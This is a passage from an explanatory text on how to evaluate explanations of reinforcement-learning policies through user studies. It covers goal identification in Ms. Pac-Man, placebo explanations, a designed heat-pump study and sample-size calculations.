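Only the video helped people identify all four goals. Even with the video, they often confused the agent that ate dots with the one that hunted ghosts, probably because both spend much of their time eating.

The 34.9% accuracy for future rewards depends largely on one goal. People identified the agent trying to lose a life 50.5% of the time, but averaged only about 30% on the other three goals. Only that agent expected negative rewards, so participants could identify it from the minus sign without understanding the rest of the chart. If Towers and colleagues had replaced this goal with one that earned positive rewards, overall accuracy might have been close to what guessing would produce.

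People can also score well on one answer just by choosing it often. When the explanation was the next-action sentence, people identified the surviving agent 46.5% of the time, but they chose "survive" for 36% of all the questions, when it was the right answer for only 25%. Towers and colleagues suspect that people preferred to believe the agent was playing sensibly.

With the saliency map, the most popular answer was wrong for all four agents. Such a map can show that a ghost influenced the agent's decision, but not whether the agent's goal was to eat it, avoid it or run into it. People seem to have relied on their own ideas about which parts of the screen matter for each goal.

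### Confidence and reported understanding

Participants were confident in more than half of their answers about the next-action sentence, and 72% of those confident answers were wrong. When they were very confident, they were right only 10 times out of 48. Accuracy mostly rose with confidence for the video, but confidence was a poor predictor of accuracy for the other three explanations.

Reported understanding was no better a guide. People rated the next-action sentence almost as high as the video, although accuracy differed by 24 percentage points. The chart of future rewards had the lowest rating but the second-highest accuracy. People were probably rating how easy each explanation was to read. "The agent will move left" is clear but gives almost no information about the agent's goal.

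Towers and colleagues acknowledge that their study has limits. Some participants found the instructions or explanations confusing, nobody checked whether participants were still paying attention, and four questions per explanation are few for judging any one person. The agents also sometimes played badly, which would make their goals harder to recognise. These problems could have lowered the accuracy scores, but they don't explain why people felt so sure of wrong answers.

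### Tasks that require understanding

A better study measures what people can do with an explanation. Gyevnar and Towers (2025) describe several suitable tasks in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* and argue that researchers should choose among them based on the explanation's purpose. They illustrate the tasks with a small game in which a trained soldier protects farmers from skeletons.

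In an action-prediction task, the participant sees the soldier's situation and picks its next move. The task is easy to score, works in most settings, and shows whether someone can follow the policy for one decision. But some actions are easy to guess, and a person who predicts one move may have no idea where the next hundred will lead, as with the Mountain Car formulas. The task also can't test explanations that state the next action, because the participant would only have to copy it.

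In a harder version, participants say what would have to change for the soldier to act differently. In one example, the soldier would have time to attack the nearest skeleton if the villager were three squares closer. Gyevnar and Towers note that this task favours decision trees, because a reader can run the changed situation through the tree and see if the action changes.

In a goal-identification task, the participant chooses from a list of things the soldier might be trying to achieve, such as protecting the villager, killing skeletons or dying as soon as possible. Correct answers show that people understand what the policy is for, which action prediction can miss. However, researchers have to train a separate agent for each goal, and the result can depend heavily on which goals are on the list, as the minus sign in the Ms. Pac-Man study shows. Researchers could also ask about the next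 sub-goal, such as crossing a bridge. This would be useful for long tasks, but there is no agreed way to determine an agent's true sub-goals, so researchers might have to label them by hand.

*Finding a fault.* Gyevnar and Towers recommend the prediction tasks above as tests of whether an explanation would help a developer debug. A more direct test is to show people a faulty policy and see if they notice the fault.

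*Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) describes a study with 280 people. Participants watched an agent collect coloured balls on a grid with patches of lava, and corrected its moves. A program then chose the new policy that best fitted their corrections. Overall, the new policy could be better or worse than the old one. Some participants compared the two policies on the board where they had made the corrections, and others on a board where the policies' scores differed most.

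When the new policy was worse, people who saw the high-contrast board chose the better policy 72.7% of the time, compared with 42.0% for people who saw the original board. When the new policy was better, the two groups did about equally well. If the experiment had included only cases where the new policy was better, it would have missed the main benefit of the high-contrast board.

The satisfaction ratings would not have revealed it either. The two groups were about equally satisfied, averaging 4.90 for the high-contrast board and 4.98 for the original. People who saw the original board gave significantly higher ratings for how well the demonstrations showed the effect of their feedback. That rating may well have been accurate, since they saw exactly what their corrections had changed, but it didn't measure whether they could recognise a bad policy.

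A study can test understanding by having participants work with the agent. For example, a participant could control a farmer while the trained policy controls the soldier, and the researcher could measure the team's score or count how often the two get in each other's way. This test is closest to how an operator would use an explanation on the job. But a skilled player might score well without reading the explanation, so the results mean little unless another group plays without one.

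Gyevnar and Towers also suggest recording how long people take, but they describe time as very noisy. In the Ms. Pac-Man study, the time people took differed detectably between correct and incorrect answers for only one of the four explanations, the next-action sentence. With that explanation, people who answered correctly took longer, perhaps because they had to imagine what the action might lead to.

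### What ratings are good for

Gyevnar and Towers still recommend asking people what they think of an explanation. People may refuse to use one they dislike, so ratings can help predict whether they will adopt it. Their answers can also reveal practical problems, such as small print or a confusing layout, that a score wouldn't show.

Confidence ratings are most useful when researchers compare them with accuracy. Suppose two explanations each lead to 60% correct answers, but people are confident in their mistakes with one and unsure of them with the other. The second explanation is safer, because an unsure operator can stop and check. Gyevnar and Towers warn that an explanation that gives people strong false beliefs could leave them worse off than no explanation.

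Ratings can't stand in for a test of understanding, though, and neither can a poll of first impressions like the one about INTERPRETER.

### Weaknesses in existing studies

Including people in a study doesn't guarantee useful evidence. Pičulin and colleagues collected 607 papers with user studies and found that most of the studies lack reproducibility, a discussion of their limitations, a comparison with a baseline, or placebo explanations. They also found that the participants and tasks rarely resembled the real users and application.

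A baseline is a comparison group that works without the explanation. If 80% of people predict a policy's actions correctly with a decision tree, the tree may have helped them, or the actions may be obvious, as some were in Anderson and colleagues' war game. The ReShap test of a Ms. Pac-Man tree had no comparison group, so even a perfect score would have been hard to interpret.

Unrealistic users and tasks can make an explanation method look better than it is. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* repeats an earlier experiment on detecting fraud in online shopping, without some of the simplifying assumptions that had made the original unlike the real job. The researchers found no evidence that the explanations were useful in that setting, a very different conclusion from the original one. One repeat doesn't settle whether the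 explanations are useless, but it shows that seemingly trivial design details can change an experiment's conclusion.

To reproduce a study, other researchers need to see exactly what participants saw and how the team scored the answers. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025), a survey of studies with users, recommends standard reporting guidelines. Towers and colleagues set a good example by publishing their trained networks, videos of the agents and the anonymous survey answers, so anyone can check the analysis or try another explanation on the same four goals.

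### Placebo explanations

In medicine, a placebo is a treatment with no active ingredient. Researchers use it to separate the effect of a drug from the effect of being treated. A *placebo explanation* looks like an explanation but contains no information that helps the reader with the task.

According to *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018), most studies compare an explanation with no explanation at all, and a placebo, meaning an explanation with no real content, could help correct for people's tendency to respond well to any explanation. The idea comes from a 1978 experiment by Ellen Langer and colleagues, in which people asked others to let them go ahead at a photocopier. When the favour was small, an empty reason (that they had to make copies) worked about as well as a real one. People may react to an AI system's explanations in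 the same way.

In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) had participants practise chess puzzles with a program that recommended the best move. The placebo explanation for one move was "This move is the most advantageous", which participants already knew from the recommendation. The useful explanation was "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". A fork is an attack on two pieces at once, and a player who learns to look for forks can find them in other puzzles.

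On new puzzles without help, people who had read the useful explanations scored significantly higher than people who had read the placebos. The two groups' ratings of the program and its explanations didn't differ significantly. The evidence on scores is weaker than it looks because the researchers discarded 163 of the 371 attempts at the new puzzles. In those attempts, people hadn't finished, had taken over five minutes or had made more than ten mistakes. Removing the worst attempts after the test can distort a comparison if one group produced more of them.

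The same team ran a larger and cleaner experiment, *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), with 189 people. Participants had to choose the best age, from 62 to 70, for someone to start claiming a US state pension. After each of ten practice cases, everyone saw the correct age, and one group saw nothing else. When the answer was 70, for example, the placebo group also read that claiming at 70 would bring that person the most money in the long run. The third group read that people who live long should claim later because their monthly payments will be larger. Everyone then did ten new cases without help.

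| Group | Average error, in years |
|---|---|
| No explanation | 2.87 |
| Placebo | 3.05 |
| Useful explanation | 2.52 |

People given useful explanations made significantly smaller errors than people given placebos, but the two groups were about equally satisfied with the program. The difference in errors between useful explanations and no explanation fell just short of significance (p = 0.073), though the difference in accuracy bonuses was significant.

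People who made smaller errors tended to rate the explanations as more helpful, whichever kind they had read. Their ratings therefore seem to partly reflect how well they thought they had done. If so, a researcher could raise the ratings for any explanation by making the test easier.

Shymanski and colleagues expected people to be more satisfied with a placebo than with no explanation, but they didn't find this in either experiment. A placebo group is still useful because reading an explanation takes time and may make people think harder about the problem or feel more sure of themselves. A placebo has these effects too, so any remaining difference between the groups is more likely to come from the content of the real explanation.

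Another option is to show people a real explanation that belongs to a different case. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) used this method to test explanations written by a language model. Participants judged how large a prediction system's error was, and all of them could see the same technical information about the prediction. They were right 45.0% of the time without a written explanation, 47.9% with the right one and 45.8% with one written for another case. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. Yet the right explanations made people significantly more confident, and the mismatched ones seemed to as well, though that effect narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051), so measuring confidence alone would have made the explanations look effective.

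However, a mismatched explanation can mislead people, which could make the real one look good by comparison. Shymanski and colleagues consider random, misleading or false explanations generally inappropriate as baselines, while *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* suggests random explanations as one possible baseline. A true but uninformative explanation seems the safer choice for testing whether readers learn anything from a policy.

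### A study of a heat-pump policy

The following plan applies these lessons to an invented policy for a heat pump with two settings, high and low. The policy is a small tree:

- If the room is below the comfort limit, run high.
- Otherwise, if there is hard frost outside and it is before 6 a.m., run high.
- Otherwise, run low.

The claim suggested earlier is that householders with no technical training can use the tree to name the pump's setting correctly nine times out of ten, taking no more than 30 seconds for each answer.

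The participants should be people who own a heat pump or are about to get one, including older people and people who are uncomfortable with diagrams. Computer science students would be easier to find, but testing them wouldn't show whether heat pump owners understand the policy. If participants have to pass an entry test, they should take it before the researcher assigns them to groups. Otherwise, a confusing explanation could screen out the weaker readers in one group and give that group an unfair advantage.

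The researcher randomly assigns people to three groups. All of them read the same introduction and see the same sample of the pump's ordinary operation, so that people without the tree have a fair chance to learn by watching. One group then gets the tree, another gets nothing more, and the third gets a placebo diagram. The diagram has boxes for the hour, the two temperatures and the comfort limit, with arrows from them to a box labelled "choose the setting that best balances comfort and cost". It is true and looks like an explanation, but it doesn't show when the pump runs high.

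The test should use situations that weren't in the sample, because people might remember the ones that were. "High" and "low" should each be correct half the time. If the researcher picked hours at random from a whole year, "low" would probably be right so often that people could score well by always choosing it. People can guess without the tree that the pump heats a cold room, so the test also needs plenty of situations in which common sense gives the wrong answer, such as a warm room at 4 a.m. during a hard frost.

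Each participant should see two pumps in random order, one with a sound policy and one with a faulty policy. The sound pump follows the tree above. The faulty pump reverses the frost test, so it heats warm rooms on mild nights but not on frosty ones. For each pump, participants in the tree group see the tree that pump follows. After predicting a pump's settings, participants read what the household wants from it and say whether they would accept its controller.

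The researcher should report the results for the two pumps separately, because an average would hide a bias toward approval. Someone who accepts everything would be right about the sound pump and wrong about the faulty one, for an average of 50%. People showed this kind of bias in the first capture-the-flag experiment.

If the tree only imitates a network, the researcher should score each answer twice, once against the tree and once against the network, because the result also depends on the tree's fidelity, or how often it matches the network. Suppose the two match in 80% of the test situations because the test includes many frosty nights, when they often disagree. A reader who followed the tree perfectly would still mispredict what the network does with the pump in the other 20%, and redrawing the tree more clearly wouldn't help.

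*Ratings.* Participants should rate their confidence after each answer, and rate the explanation at the end.

*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* also recommends running a small trial and registering the plan publicly before the study starts. The plan should specify the main comparison, the rules for excluding participants and how to score an answer that takes more than 30 seconds. Without a registered plan, a researcher who measures accuracy, time, confidence and satisfaction could report only whichever result favours the tree.

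Even a good result from this study wouldn't show that householders will look at the tree when the pump gets loud at night. To find that out, the researcher would have to give the tree to people at home and follow them through a winter.

### How many people does the study need?

Small studies can miss real effects. *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (2023) reviewed 220 papers with user studies and criticised the field for not justifying its sample sizes. A researcher can justify a sample size with a short calculation.

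Suppose people without the tree get 50% of the answers right by guessing, and the researcher wants to be able to detect an improvement to 65%. Two other choices determine the number of people:

- *Significance* of 5% means that if the tree makes no difference, there is a 5% chance that the study will find one anyway.
- *Power* of 80% means that if the true figures are 65% and 50%, there is an 80% chance that the study will detect the difference.

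If each person gives one answer, the number of people in each group is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)<sup>2</sup> × (0.65 × 0.35 + 0.50 × 0.50) / (0.65 − 0.50)<sup>2</sup> ≈ 167

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The middle part measures how much the answers vary by chance, and the last part is the square of the difference to detect. A slightly more cautious version of the formula gives 170 people per group, or about 510 for all three groups. Comparing the tree group with each of the other two creates two chances of a false positive. If the researcher allows for this by halving the significance level for each comparison, the simpler formula gives about 202 people per group.

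The number of people a study needs depends mostly on the size of the improvement it is meant to detect. About 20 people per group would be enough to detect an improvement from 50% to 90%, but detecting one from 50% to 55% would take more than 1,500 per group. Many experiments on policies had 10 to 25 people, either per group or in total. If each person gives one answer, groups of that size can detect only very large improvements.

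User studies can be fairly cheap. Towers and colleagues paid each participant £5 for about 15 minutes, and at that rate 510 people would cost £2,550. Recruiting 510 heat pump owners would cost more, as would recruiting specialists such as plant operators.

A significant difference between the groups would show that the tree helps, but not that readers are right nine times out of ten, which was the original claim. If 153 of the 170 people with the tree answered correctly, their accuracy would be 90%, with a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points, so the true figure could be as low as about 85%. The researcher should report this range as well as the comparison.

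### Repeated answers from the same people

Asking 17 people per group ten questions each gives 170 answers, but usually less information than 170 answers from different people, because one person's answers tend to be alike. Someone who misreads "otherwise" in the tree may get most of the ten questions wrong for that one reason, and the researcher then learns little from the nine answers after the first.

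Statisticians measure this similarity with a correlation, *ρ*, which is 0 if one person's answers are no more alike than answers from different people, and 1 if each person is either always right or always wrong. If everyone gives *m* answers, the study needs 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ* times as many answers in total as it would if *ρ* were 0. The table gives examples for ten answers per person.

| Correlation between one person's answers | People per group | Answers per group |
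|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17 | 170 |
| 0.2 | 48 | 480 |
| 0.5 | 94 | 940 |
| 1 | 170 | 1,700 |

Asking each person several questions still helps unless the correlation between their answers is very high. With a correlation of 0.2, asking ten questions each would cut the number of people needed from 170 to 48, which could make a study of specialists possible. But ten answers from one person give only as much information as single answers from about 3.6 people, and no number of extra questions could raise that above five. Researchers can estimate the correlation from a trial run, and their analysis should account for which answers came from the same person.

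The same reasoning applies to the situations in the test. If everyone sees the same ten situations, one bad choice affects a tenth of all the answers, and recruiting more people won't correct it. Towers and colleagues used 80 combinations of screen and agent for a similar reason, with five people answering each. For the heat pump, the researcher could prepare a few hundred situations and give each participant a different random selection, each with the same balance of high and low settings.
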